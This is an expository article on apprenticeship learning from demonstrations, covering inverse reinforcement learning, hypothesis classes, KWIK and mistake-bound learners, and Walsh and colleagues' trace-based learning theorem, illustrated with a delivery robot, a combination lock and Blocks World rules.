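# Apprenticeship learning across hypothesis classes and unseen tasks

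## What does it mean to learn from demonstrations, and what must the learner assume?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by observing a person or another program that already performs the task. It is also called "imitation learning" or "learning from demonstration" (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, where the program improves by trial and error on a numerical reward that somebody must first write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives highway driving as a case where this is hard. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane and pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could state this trade-off as a formula, whereas showing a learner how to drive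 is much easier.

Research on learning from demonstrations began with robots and vehicles. Companies now fine-tune language models on questions paired with good written answers, and *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is also a problem of learning from demonstrations. Most papers call the source of the demonstrations the "expert", but "demonstrator" is safer because many of the results hold even when the source is mediocre.

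### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot carries parcels across an office floor divided into a 10-by-10 grid of cells, from a loading bay in the south-west corner to a mailroom in the north-east corner. In each cell it can try to move north, south, east or west. One time in ten its wheels slip and it stays where it is. A few cells are wet. An operator steers the robot by joystick for several trips, and the robot records each cell it passes through and the joystick's direction there.

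The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here the 100 cells), a set of actions (the four moves), a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon H, the number of steps in one run. The probabilities P are called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Suppose the reward is 50 for reaching the mailroom, −1 for each attempted move and −5 for entering a wet cell, and a run ends on arrival or after 40 steps.

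A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. Its value is the average total reward it collects, V(π) = E[r₁ + … + r_H]. The shortest trip needs 18 successful moves, which take 20 attempts on average because of slips, so a policy that follows a short dry route has a value of about 30. If the route crosses two wet cells, the value drops to about 20. Some papers set no horizon and instead multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

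A demonstration is one recorded run of states and actions, usually without the rewards. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner the usual aim of producing, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is at most ε below the demonstrator's. The sample complexity is the number of demonstrations, queries or steps this takes. The learner is compared with the demonstrator, not the best possible policy, so if the operator drives through the puddle on every trip, a robot that scores 20 has succeeded. In offline imitation, the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. In interactive imitation, it can also drive by itself and ask the operator what to do in the cells it reaches.

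### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example and fits a policy by supervised learning, typically by choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the operator went east on seven of eight visits to a cell, the cloned policy goes east there with probability 7/8. The method needs no reward and no further driving, and Cevher's lecture course *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as the only one of five approaches that needs no access to the environment. It is weak in cells the operator never entered, because the recordings contain no examples for them. One wrong move can carry the robot into a region where further wrong moves become likely.

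In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward function that explains the operator's behaviour, then computes a policy that does well on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as asking "why" the demonstrator acts and not only "how". This is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the operator's. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) by characterising the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. To test a guess about the reward, the learner must also work out how a good policy for that guess would behave, which requires either the dynamics or a chance to try things out.

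### Two founding papers

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, both at Stanford University, found a way to live with the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. For the robot, φ might record whether a cell is wet and whether it is the mailroom. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where the vector μ(π), its *feature expectations*, gives the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. Let μ_E be the same vector for the demonstrator. If the learner finds a policy with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, then

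|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every w of length at most 1. The true weights are among these (after rescaling), so nobody has to identify them. A robot that enters wet cells as rarely as the operator did, and reaches the mailroom as promptly, does as well as the operator whatever a wet cell costs.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it picks the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every listed policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no choice of weights gives a margin above ε. A mixture of the listed policies, which draws one at random at the start of each run, then matches the demonstrator's feature expectations to within ε.

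With k features, 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations suffice. The main attraction of this result is that the number does not depend on how many states there are. However, the bound is very pessimistic. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. For an error of 1 on a scale that runs to 100 (ε = 1), with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is about ten million demonstrations, but in the experiment a few were enough to come close to the demonstrator's performance.

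They also tested the method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was to hit as many cars as possible. Because the method includes no check on whether a demonstrated goal is worth copying, the learned policy reproduced this style too, averaging 0.133 on the collision feature compared with 0.117 in the demonstration.

That work assumed the dynamics were known. A year later, Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the reward is given and the dynamics are unknown. Existing algorithms with guarantees learned the dynamics by deliberately steering into unfamiliar states, which is risky with a real helicopter. (The first crash in their own helicopter project happened while a human pilot was exploring the limits of the controls.) They proposed a method that avoids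 deliberate exploration and starts from recordings of a teacher's flights. The learner fits a model of the dynamics to the recordings, computes a near-optimal policy for the model and flies it. If the result is about as good as the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the failed flight to the data and fits the model again.

This process ends because, with finitely many states, the learner's policy can do clearly worse than the teacher's only a limited number of times. Enough flights by the teacher make the model accurate in the states the teacher visits, so the model gives the right value for the teacher's policy. The learner's new policy looks at least as good as the teacher's in the model, since the learner could have chosen the teacher's policy instead. If the new policy then does clearly worse in real flight, the model must be wrong about some states and actions along the way, and the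 failed flight supplies data on them.

The numbers of rounds and teacher flights both grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The growth is still steep, since the sufficient number of flights rises with the cube of the number of states and the fifth power of the horizon. Abbeel and Ng note that the teacher need not fly well, as long as the flights pass through the states a good policy would use.

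A commentary from the time, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, questions this scheme's use of an approximate policy computed on an approximate model. The proof does account for the model's error. If the transition probabilities are off by at most ε in every state a policy reaches, the policy's value is off by at most H²ε times the largest reward. Because this bound grows with the square of the horizon H, it is weak for long tasks.

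### What the learner takes for granted

Both guarantees depend on a choice the designer makes before seeing any data. For one, the designer restricts rewards to linear functions of known features, and for the other, the designer restricts the dynamics to a particular form. The set of candidate functions a learner searches is called its *hypothesis class* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning*, 2014). Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the true function, and misspecification means that it does not.

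A learner needs such a restriction. The textbook's example is a rule that predicts a papaya will be tasty only if somebody has already tasted it. The rule fits the data perfectly but is useless for choosing new papayas. The equivalent rule for the robot repeats the operator's move in every recorded cell and moves at random everywhere else.

How much a restriction saves is easy to compute for a finite class 𝓗. A candidate that errs with probability above ε agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the candidates gives the bound in the lecture slides of Ben David (2024): under realizability, m > log(|𝓗|/δ)/ε examples suffice. Suppose the operator always makes the same move in the same cell. The class of all such policies has 4¹⁰⁰ members, and for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 1,417 examples. Now divide the floor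 into four quadrants and allow only one direction per quadrant. That leaves 4⁴ = 256 policies and a bound of 86. (The examples have to be independent, which successive cells on one trip are not, so neither figure converts directly into a number of trips.)

None of the 256 policies delivers the parcel. In the last quadrant the robot has to go both north and east, and a robot limited to one direction there ends up against a wall, so more demonstrations would not help. Abbeel and Ng found the same limit on their large grid in 2004, where they also tried policies with a single rule for each block of 16 by 16 cells. These did better than pure memorising when there were few demonstrations, but they never reached the demonstrator's level, however many demonstrations they had.

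Misspecification can also be mild. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by at most a small amount in every state, the 2004 algorithm loses no more than a constant multiple of that amount. For example, if the robot has no feature for a meeting room, an operator's slight preference for keeping away from it does little harm to the result, though a strong preference could ruin it.

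### Four places to put the assumption

The designer can place the hypothesis class on any of four objects, and each choice takes something different for granted.

| Class placed on | Example for the robot | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | One slip probability for dry cells, one for wet | Cells with the same surface behave alike | A worn tile that slips more than its neighbours |
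| Reward | A weighted sum of arrivals, moves and wet cells | The operator cares about nothing else | A wish to avoid the meeting room |
| Policy | One fixed direction per cell | The operator always steers the same way in a given cell | An operator who varies the route |
| Value function | A linear function of remaining distance and wet cells ahead | These two numbers settle how well a trip will go | A dead end close to the mailroom |

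Restricting the policy to a class and restricting the reward to a class are nearly opposite assumptions. As Joshi and colleagues define them, the first leaves the reward arbitrary and the second leaves the demonstrator's behaviour arbitrary. The difference is large even on this small floor, which has 48,620 shortest routes from the loading bay to the mailroom, all equally good if the floor is dry. A policy class has to contain the operator's particular way of choosing among them, including habits and whims. A reward class only has to score arrivals and moves, but it gives no information about which move leads where, so the learner must get the dynamics from somewhere else.

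The value function lies between the two. Here it means Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator's policy. It satisfies Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V(s′)], where V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state s′, so it combines the reward, the dynamics and the demonstrator's later choices. It also leaves out detail that a policy has to include. For example, moving north and moving east from the loading bay of a dry floor have the same Q. Viano and colleagues observe that a learner who only wants to match the demonstrator's return need not reproduce how the demonstrator breaks such ties.

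### Two senses of generalising

Researchers in this field use "generalising" in two senses. The first is proving a result that holds across many hypothesis classes. In 2005, Abbeel and Ng needed separate arguments for dynamics given by a finite table and for linear dynamics. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) replaced these with a single condition, for a setting where a teacher watches the learner act and can then supply a trace, a recorded run that includes the rewards. If some prediction algorithm can learn the transitions and rewards with only polynomially many mistakes, then polynomially many useful traces are enough for the learner to do about as well as the teacher. The condition builds on two older models of learning, KWIK ("knows what it knows") and the mistake bound, and it covers tables, linear dynamics and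 several kinds of rules about objects.

The other achievement is performing a task that nobody demonstrated. Suppose the mailroom moves to the north-west corner, or the company sends the robot to another floor. A cloned policy still heads north-east. The slip probabilities carry over if the new floor has the same surfaces, and the reward weights carry over if wet cells are still worth avoiding. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this as an advantage of learning rewards, because a reward function compactly describes what the demonstrator prefers and remains a useful starting point when the new setting differs mildly, for example by having additional states. How useful it remains depends on what has changed. If the first floor had no ramps, the demonstrations put no constraint on the weight for ramps.

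A learner with a guarantee that covers many hypothesis classes may still fail on new tasks. Consider the class in which every cell and action has its own transition probabilities, unrelated to the rest. Walsh and colleagues' theorem covers this class, so the robot needs only polynomially many traces on any one floor. But a robot that has mastered ten floors has learned nothing about the eleventh, because the class allows any transition probabilities there. To do better, it needs an assumption that links the floors, such as the same slip probabilities on the same type of surface. The theorem treats one MDP at a time and makes no such assumption. Conversely, a robot that successfully carries its slip probabilities from floor to floor may be relying on one narrow class, with no proof that covers any other.

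## What can be learned from a teacher that cannot be learned alone?

A lone learner may need an enormous number of attempts at a task that one demonstration would teach. The standard example is opening a combination lock. In 2010, Walsh and colleagues proved a theorem that covers a large group of such tasks, along with many that a learner could manage alone. The theorem applies when the learner always goes before the teacher.

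### The protocol

Each episode begins in a start state s₀, which can differ between episodes. The learner acts until the task ends or H steps have passed, and it sees every state and reward along the way. A teacher with its own policy π_T watches. If the teacher thinks π_T would have done better, it may then supply a trace, a recording of π_T run from the same s₀. The learner adds the trace to its data before the next episode.

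Walsh and colleagues leave open how the teacher decides when to supply a trace. One rule they used in experiments was to supply one if, at any step, the learner's action had a Q-value more than ε below that of the teacher's choice. The trace starts at s₀ and follows the teacher's route, so it may never pass through the state where the learner went wrong. If the delivery robot turns into a dead end halfway across the floor, the operator drives from the loading bay to the mailroom by a route that avoids the dead end, rather than showing the robot how to get out.

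In Abbeel and Ng's 2005 scheme, the teacher gave all its demonstrations before learning started, whereas here the teacher can wait and see what the learner gets wrong.

Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, the learner also sees rewards, both its own and the teacher's. When the operator drives through a puddle, the trace contains a reward of −5 for the wet cell. The robot can use this as information about the floor, without inferring the operator's preferences, and plan a dry route that may be better than the operator's. But somebody must be able to measure the reward, so the protocol does not help with a task like highway driving. It suits tasks where success is easy to score but the learner does not know what its actions will do.

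### Counting the useful traces

A teacher that is not optimal may offer a trace to a learner that already does better. To avoid counting such traces against the learner, Walsh and colleagues define a *valid trace*. Let V_T be the value of the teacher's policy from s₀, and V_A the value of the policy the learner has just used. The trace is valid, with accuracy ε, if

V_T − ε > V_A.

Suppose ε is 4 and the operator's route is worth 30. A trace is valid if the robot's own policy was worth less than 26. If the robot has found a dry route worth 30 and the operator keeps demonstrating a wet one worth 20, none of those traces are valid.

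The measure of success adapts an older one for lone learners, called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes"). Under the definition in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009), an algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it acts more than ε worse than optimally on only polynomially many steps. The polynomial may involve the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The definition does not restrict when the bad steps happen or how bad they are.

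A learner is *PAC-MDP-Trace* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it receives only polynomially many valid traces over its lifetime. This definition compares the learner with the teacher instead of the best policy, and it counts traces instead of steps. The polynomial is in the number of actions, the largest reward, 1/(1 − γ) and |M|, the complexity of describing the dynamics and rewards. The printed definition omits 1/ε and 1/δ, but the bounds Walsh and colleagues derive from it also depend on accuracy and confidence. Using |M| matters because a short description can cover a huge number of states. For example, a panel of 30 switches has about a billion settings, but a rule about which switches open a door fits on one line.

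Taken literally, the definition makes every learner PAC-MDP-Trace if the teacher never supplies a trace, even a learner that stands still. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison restate the measure as the number of episodes in which V_A falls below V_T − ε. This number equals the definition's count of traces only if the teacher supplies a trace after every such episode.

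### Learners that abstain and learners that guess

To plan, the learner needs a model that predicts the next state and the reward for each state and action. Whether a few traces are enough depends on how hard these predictions are to learn. Research on learners without a teacher had already produced a strict standard for learning such predictions, called KWIK. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced it with a small navigation problem.

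An agent travels repeatedly through a road network with three routes to its destination. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It first tries the middle route, which costs 13. Equal weights fit every cost it has observed, and under those weights each of the other routes would cost 14. An agent that trusts this fit takes the middle route forever, although the top route costs 12. It cannot infer the top route's cost from its data, because one road on that route has a feature vector that is not a linear combination of those it has observed. An agent that checks for this can provisionally assign that road a cost of zero, try it, and discover that the top route costs less.

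KWIK makes this check a formal requirement. An adversary picks a target function from a known hypothesis class and presents inputs one at a time, in any order. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or abstains by answering "I don't know". If it abstains, it sees the output, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the number of abstentions must stay below a bound, ideally polynomial.

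For example, a KWIK learner can learn the probability that the robot's wheels slip by abstaining on the first (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) attempted moves and from then on predicting the frequency it has observed. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, it abstains 738 times. If wet and dry cells have separate slip probabilities, the total is about 1,750. If each of the 400 combinations of cell and move has its own, the total is about 775,000. All three classes are KWIK-learnable, but the number of abstentions depends heavily on the assumptions about the floor.

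In Nick Littlestone's older *mistake-bound* model, the learner cannot abstain, and its total number of mistakes must be at most polynomial. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) explains that a KWIK learner with at most B abstentions becomes a mistake-bound learner with at most B mistakes if it guesses whenever it would have abstained.

The reverse conversion, from a learner that makes few mistakes to one that makes none, can require exponentially many abstentions. Balsubramani's example is a function that is positive on exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A learner that always predicts "negative" makes one mistake, when the positive string turns up, and then knows the function. A learner that may never be wrong has to abstain on up to 2ⁿ − 1 strings. For any class of 1,024 functions with yes-or-no outputs, an algorithm in Balsubramani's survey that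 may make one mistake abstains at most 64 times, compared with up to 1,023 times for the version that may make none.

The mistake-bound model applies only to deterministic functions, but the robot's wheels slip at random. Walsh and colleagues therefore define a *mistake-bounded predictor* (MBP), which must always make a prediction and then receives a label that may be noisy. A prediction counts as a mistake if it differs by more than ε from the true function, such as the true slip probability, regardless of whether the wheels slipped that time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the class.

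| Model | May the learner abstain? | When does it see an output? | What must be limited? | Can outcomes be random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK | Yes | After abstaining | Abstentions, with no mistakes allowed | Yes |
| Mistake bound | No | After a mistake | Mistakes | No |
| MBP | No | After every prediction | Mistakes | Yes |

Every class that is learnable in the KWIK or mistake-bound model is MBP-learnable. The mistake-bound case is immediate because the mistake-bound and MBP models coincide without noise. For a KWIK class, the predictor runs the KWIK algorithm and outputs an arbitrary guess whenever that algorithm abstains. It also withholds any labels the KWIK algorithm would not normally receive, so that algorithm's guarantee still applies. The predictor then makes mistakes only when the KWIK algorithm abstains, which happens a limited number of times.

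MBP learners can also be combined. Suppose a task gives a random reward between 0 and R_max when an unknown set of conditions holds, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The sign of the reward shows whether the conditions held, so a mistake-bound learner can find the conditions while a KWIK learner estimates the reward distribution. If the random rewards could be as low as the penalty, a low reward would not show whether the conditions held, and the argument for combining the two learners would fail.

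### A lock with ten tumblers

Suppose the mailroom now has a door with a combination lock. The lock has ten tumblers, each either up or down, and opens at exactly one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. A wrong setting has no effect.

A robot on its own can only try settings one after another. Each failure rules out one setting and gives no information about the rest, so in the worst case the robot opens the door on attempt 1,024. With twenty tumblers, the worst case is over a million attempts. The lock is hard because it gives no partial feedback. If each tumbler clicked in its correct position, the robot could solve them separately.

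With a teacher, one trace is enough however many tumblers the lock has, because it shows the door opening at a particular setting. The number of attempts a learner needs alone grows exponentially with the number of tumblers. This difference is the clearest case of a learner getting something from a teacher that it could not feasibly get alone.

Copying the operator's movements would also open this door, so we need another example to show why the learner should build a model, such as a lock where only some of the tumblers matter.

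### Finding which conditions matter

A *conjunction* is a rule that requires several conditions to hold at once. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no conditions, and a door opens exactly when conditions 2, 5 and 9 hold. The learner knows that the rule is a conjunction of some of the ten, but not which ones or how many.

A standard mistake-bound algorithm keeps a list of the conditions that might be required, starting with all ten. It predicts "open" only if every condition on the list holds. When the door opens despite a prediction of "closed", the algorithm deletes every condition that did not hold, since the door does not require it. The table shows one possible run.

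| Conditions that hold | Prediction | Outcome | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | Closed | Open (mistake) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 | Closed | Closed | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 |
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | Closed | Open (mistake) | 2, 3, 5, 9 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | Open | Open | 2, 3, 5, 9 |
| 2, 5, 9 | Closed | Open (mistake) | 2, 5, 9 |

Conditions 2, 5 and 9 hold every time the door opens, so the algorithm never deletes them, and its "open" predictions are never wrong. It can only make a mistake by predicting "closed" when the door opens, and each such mistake deletes at least one of the seven irrelevant conditions. The algorithm therefore makes at most seven mistakes, and it makes all seven if the inputs rule out the irrelevant conditions one at a time.

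A KWIK learner can also handle this problem if it knows in advance that exactly three conditions matter. There are then 120 candidate rules, and it can eliminate at least one per abstention. Without that knowledge there are 1,024 candidates, and the number doubles with each extra condition. According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) or more abstentions to learn conjunctions of n variables, compared with n + 1 mistakes in the mistake-bound model.

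The lock fits the same scheme if the list has twenty entries, "up" and "down" for each tumbler. At first the learner requires all twenty to be true, which is impossible, so it predicts "closed" for every setting. The first time it sees the door open, it deletes the ten entries that were false. If all ten tumblers matter, the remaining ten entries are the combination.

Now suppose that only three of the ten tumblers matter, all ten start in random positions each morning, and each flip costs 1. After one trace, the robot can open the door, but it sets all ten tumblers to the positions it saw, while the operator flips three at most. One morning the robot makes four flips that the operator would not have made. If the extra cost exceeds ε, the operator supplies a valid trace in which the door opens with those four tumblers untouched, and the robot stops setting them. Each later valid trace removes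 at least one of the seven irrelevant tumblers, so the robot needs at most eight traces in total. A robot that only memorised the operator's movements could not tell which tumblers to leave alone.

### The theorem and its proof

The general algorithm, MBP-Agent, has two MBP learners, one for the transitions and one for the rewards. In each episode it computes and follows the best policy for its current model. It then updates both learners on every step it took and every step of the teacher's trace, if there is one. MBP-Agent is provably PAC-MDP-Trace if the transitions and rewards of the MDP are efficiently MBP-learnable.

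The proof compares each policy's real value with its value in the learner's model. As before, V_T and V_A are the real values of the teacher's and the learner's policies from s₀. Let U_T and U_A be the values of the same policies in the model. Call a state-action pair "known" if the model currently predicts its outcome accurately, and "unknown" otherwise. This distinction is only for the proof, and the learner has no list of which pairs are known.

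The main tool is the simulation lemma. If a model is accurate wherever a policy is likely to go, the policy's value in the model is close to its real value. Walsh and colleagues set the accuracy of the two learners so that, for a policy that stays among known states and actions, its modeled and real values differ by at most ε/2. So if the values differ by more than that, running the policy in the real environment must have a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state or action.

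Each episode falls into one of three cases, which give the proof's central lemma its name, explore-exploit-explain.

In the explore case, U_A and V_A differ by more than ε/2. The learner has misjudged its own policy, so its run is likely to reach an unknown state and action, where the model predicts wrongly and the learner gets a correction.

In the exploit case, U_A and V_A are within ε/2 of each other and V_A ≥ V_T − ε. The learner is doing about as well as the teacher or better, so no trace can be valid.

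**Explain.** Suppose U_A and V_A are within ε/2 of each other but V_A < V_T − ε. The learner predicts its own performance correctly, and that performance is poor. Since it chose the best policy in its model, the teacher's policy cannot look better there, so U_T ≤ U_A. Putting the inequalities together,

U_T ≤ U_A ≤ V_A + ε/2 < V_T − ε + ε/2 = V_T − ε/2.

The model's estimate of the value of the teacher's policy is therefore too low by more than ε/2. The simulation lemma implies that the teacher's run is likely to reach an unknown state-action pair, so the trace will provide data to correct the model.

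Let ε be 4 again. The robot takes a wet route worth 20, or 21 in its model, while the operator's dry route is worth 30. Since the robot prefers the wet route, the dry one can be worth at most 21 in the model, which is at least 9 below its true value. Perhaps the model's slip probability is far too high for a corridor the robot has hardly used. The robot's own driving would never reveal this error, because its predictions for the wet route are about right. The operator's trace goes down the corridor and shows that the wheels grip there.

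The theorem follows by counting mistakes. Valid traces occur only in explore or explain episodes, and in each such episode one of the MBP learners is likely to make a mistake. The learners make only polynomially many mistakes in total, so there can be only polynomially many valid traces.

The proof sketch does not quantify "likely", but the version of the simulation lemma in Abbeel and Ng's 2005 paper gives a rough figure. A policy that leaves the accurately modelled region with probability η adds at most ηHR_max to the error in its value. Suppose inaccuracies inside the region account for at most ε/4. A total error above ε/2 then requires η to exceed ε/(4HR_max). When ε is 5% of HR_max, this threshold is only 1.25% per episode. At that rate, using up a budget of seven mistakes with 95% confidence could take as many as 1,760 poor episodes, each with its own valid trace. Nothing in the lock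 is random, so every valid trace there is certain to correct something, and a small budget means that few traces are needed.

The explain case is also where the proof differs from Abbeel and Ng's. In their scheme, the teacher's initial flights already make the model accurate for the teacher's policy, so the inequality U_T < V_T − ε/2 cannot hold. Walsh and colleagues let the model be wrong about the teacher's policy and rely on later traces to correct it.

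The two classes that Abbeel and Ng treated separately both satisfy the new condition because they are KWIK-learnable. For a finite table of S states and A actions, the number of abstentions grows as S²A/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For linear dynamics in n dimensions, Walsh and colleagues say it grows as n³/ε⁴. Conjunctions are a newly covered class, since no bound for learners without a teacher covers them when the number of relevant conditions can grow with n.

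### Why pessimism needs a teacher

The conjunction learner is pessimistic, because it predicts that an action will fail unless it has evidence to the contrary. This can keep a lone learner from ever discovering an action that works. At the start, the robot's model predicts that the door stays closed at all 1,024 settings. If each attempt carries a penalty, the best plan in that model is never to try the lock. The robot then makes no mistakes, because its prediction that nothing will happen is correct every day. A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner can make, but it does not guarantee that the learner will meet the inputs on which its model is wrong.

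Algorithms with guarantees for lone learners avoid this trap through optimism. R-MAX, which Strehl and colleagues analyse, assigns the highest possible value to any action it has not tried often enough. The predicted value of the best policy in its model is therefore never much lower than the true value of the optimal policy. If the learner's policy performs as well as predicted, it is close to optimal, and if it performs worse, the learner has encountered something unknown, so the explain case cannot arise.

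To be optimistic in the right places, a learner has to know which of its predictions are guesses. A KWIK learner abstains when it would have to guess, but a mistake-bound learner does not distinguish guesses from well-founded predictions. This is why KWIK-learnability is enough to learn efficiently without a teacher and a mistake bound is not. Even an optimistic robot may need up to 1,024 attempts to open the locked door, because it has to try the settings one by one.

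With a teacher, the pessimistic robot's refusal to try the lock becomes an explain episode. The robot's prediction about its own policy is correct, but the operator does much better, and the operator's trace gives the robot a positive example it would not have looked for. Pessimism even has an advantage here, because the learner does not use episodes on actions that neither its data nor its teacher supports.

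The 2010 protocol still assumes the learner can fail and start again. The theorem limits the number of valid traces but not the damage the learner does in the episodes that prompt them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a harder setting without resets, where some errors are permanent. It constructs an agent that asks a mentor for help, performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually becomes self-sufficient.

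### Limits of the guarantee

Walsh and colleagues prove that MBP-learnability is sufficient but not that it is necessary, and in some cases a learner needs less. If nothing is random and every episode starts in the same state, a learner can match the teacher by replaying one trace. Mistakes it would make in other states do not matter, because it never reaches them. The theorem therefore does not identify which tasks are impossible to learn from traces.

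The condition can also require more teaching than the task needs. On a floor where every cell has its own slip probability, MBP-Agent may wait for the teacher's traces to learn probabilities it could safely learn by driving around. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison point out that the number of traces then grows with the number of states times the number of actions, although an agent learning alone could do without any. They changed the algorithm for this reason.

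The bound of seven mistakes and the bound on traces both require realizability, as a small change to the door example shows. Suppose the door opens when either condition 2 or condition 5 holds, so no conjunction is right. The learner sees the door open when only condition 2 holds and reduces its list to that condition. It then sees the door open when only condition 5 holds and deletes condition 2, which leaves the list empty. The learner now predicts "open" in every situation. It is wrong each time neither condition holds, and it can't correct itself because it has no conditions left to delete.

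In this case, the learner could at least detect the problem, because it would never wrongly predict "open" if the rule were a conjunction. The enumeration algorithm in Li and colleagues' paper can similarly detect when its data have ruled out every candidate. Noise makes such checks unreliable. If a faulty sensor reports just once that the door opened without condition 5, the learner deletes a condition it needs and has no rule for restoring it.

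The proof also depends on a perfect planner, because the step U_T ≤ U_A relies on the learner picking the best policy in its model. If the planner can fall short of the best by κ, the inequalities guarantee only that the model undervalues the teacher's policy by more than ε/2 − κ. Once κ reaches ε/2, a trace may agree with the model everywhere and leave the learner's behaviour unchanged.

Planning well is hardest in the compact models where traces help the most. Planning over a table of states takes computation polynomial in the number of states, but a compact model with thirty on/off switches has about a billion states. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, use a separate term, PAC-compact-MDP, for learners that take few suboptimal steps but may need more than polynomial computation to plan. The 2010 theorem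 likewise bounds how many demonstrations a learner needs but not how long it must compute to use them.

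## How are rules about objects learned from a few demonstrations?

The rules in the previous section were about one particular door. If the delivery robot instead learns that any locked door opens when the robot is next to it and carrying its key, it can open doors it has never seen. Planning researchers call a rule *lifted* if it has variables in place of particular objects, and *grounded* if it is about named objects.

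Lifted rules add the assumption that was missing in the example of the robot that had mastered ten floors, which is that the same rules govern every object on every floor. If this assumption holds, the robot needs a new plan for the eleventh floor but no new demonstrations.

### Preconditions and effects

The usual test case is Blocks World, where a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. A state is a list of facts such as On(b, c), which means that block b is on block c. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways, far too many to list the transition probabilities for each arrangement. STRIPS, a notation published by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson in 1971, instead describes each action with a single rule. The rule lists the action's *preconditions*, which must hold for the action to work, and its *effects*, the facts it adds and deletes. All other facts stay the same.

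Walsh and colleagues use a version with rewards and random effects. This is their rule for putting block B down on block To:

| Part of the rule | PutDown(B, To) |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Holding(B), Clear(To), Block(To) |
| Effect with probability 0.8 | Add On(B, To) and EmptyHand; delete Holding(B) and Clear(To) |
| Effect with probability 0.2 | No change |
| Reward | −1 |

To learn the preconditions, the learner considers every fact that mentions no objects other than B and To. The relations in this rule give nine such facts: On(B, To), On(To, B), EmptyHand, and Clear, Holding and Block for each of the two blocks. This number stays the same however many blocks are on the table.

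The conjunction learner from the previous section starts with all nine conditions and deletes those that were false when the action worked. After one successful PutDown, five remain. Two of these, Clear(B) and Block(B), are not in the true rule, but they hold whenever the arm is holding a block, so keeping them does no harm.

### Combining two learners

No single learner from the previous section handles this rule well. A KWIK learner may abstain exponentially often on long lists of preconditions, and a mistake-bound learner cannot handle random effects. Walsh and colleagues therefore combine the two in a construction called *MB-partition*.

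A mistake-bound learner predicts which of two cases applies, and each case has its own MBP learner to predict the output. As in the earlier example with random rewards, the two cases must have no outputs in common, so that the true output shows which learners to correct. Each learner makes a limited number of mistakes, and the combination is accurate whenever the learners it uses are accurate.

For STRIPS, the mistake-bound learner predicts whether the preconditions hold. If they don't, the environment returns a failure signal. If they do, the environment returns the next state, and a KWIK learner estimates the probabilities of the effects.

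The outputs must be disjoint so that the learner can tell which of its two learners to correct. Suppose there were no failure signal and an impossible action left the blocks where they were. A possible PutDown also leaves them there one time in five, so after an attempt that changed nothing, the learner could not tell whether it had violated a precondition or been unlucky.

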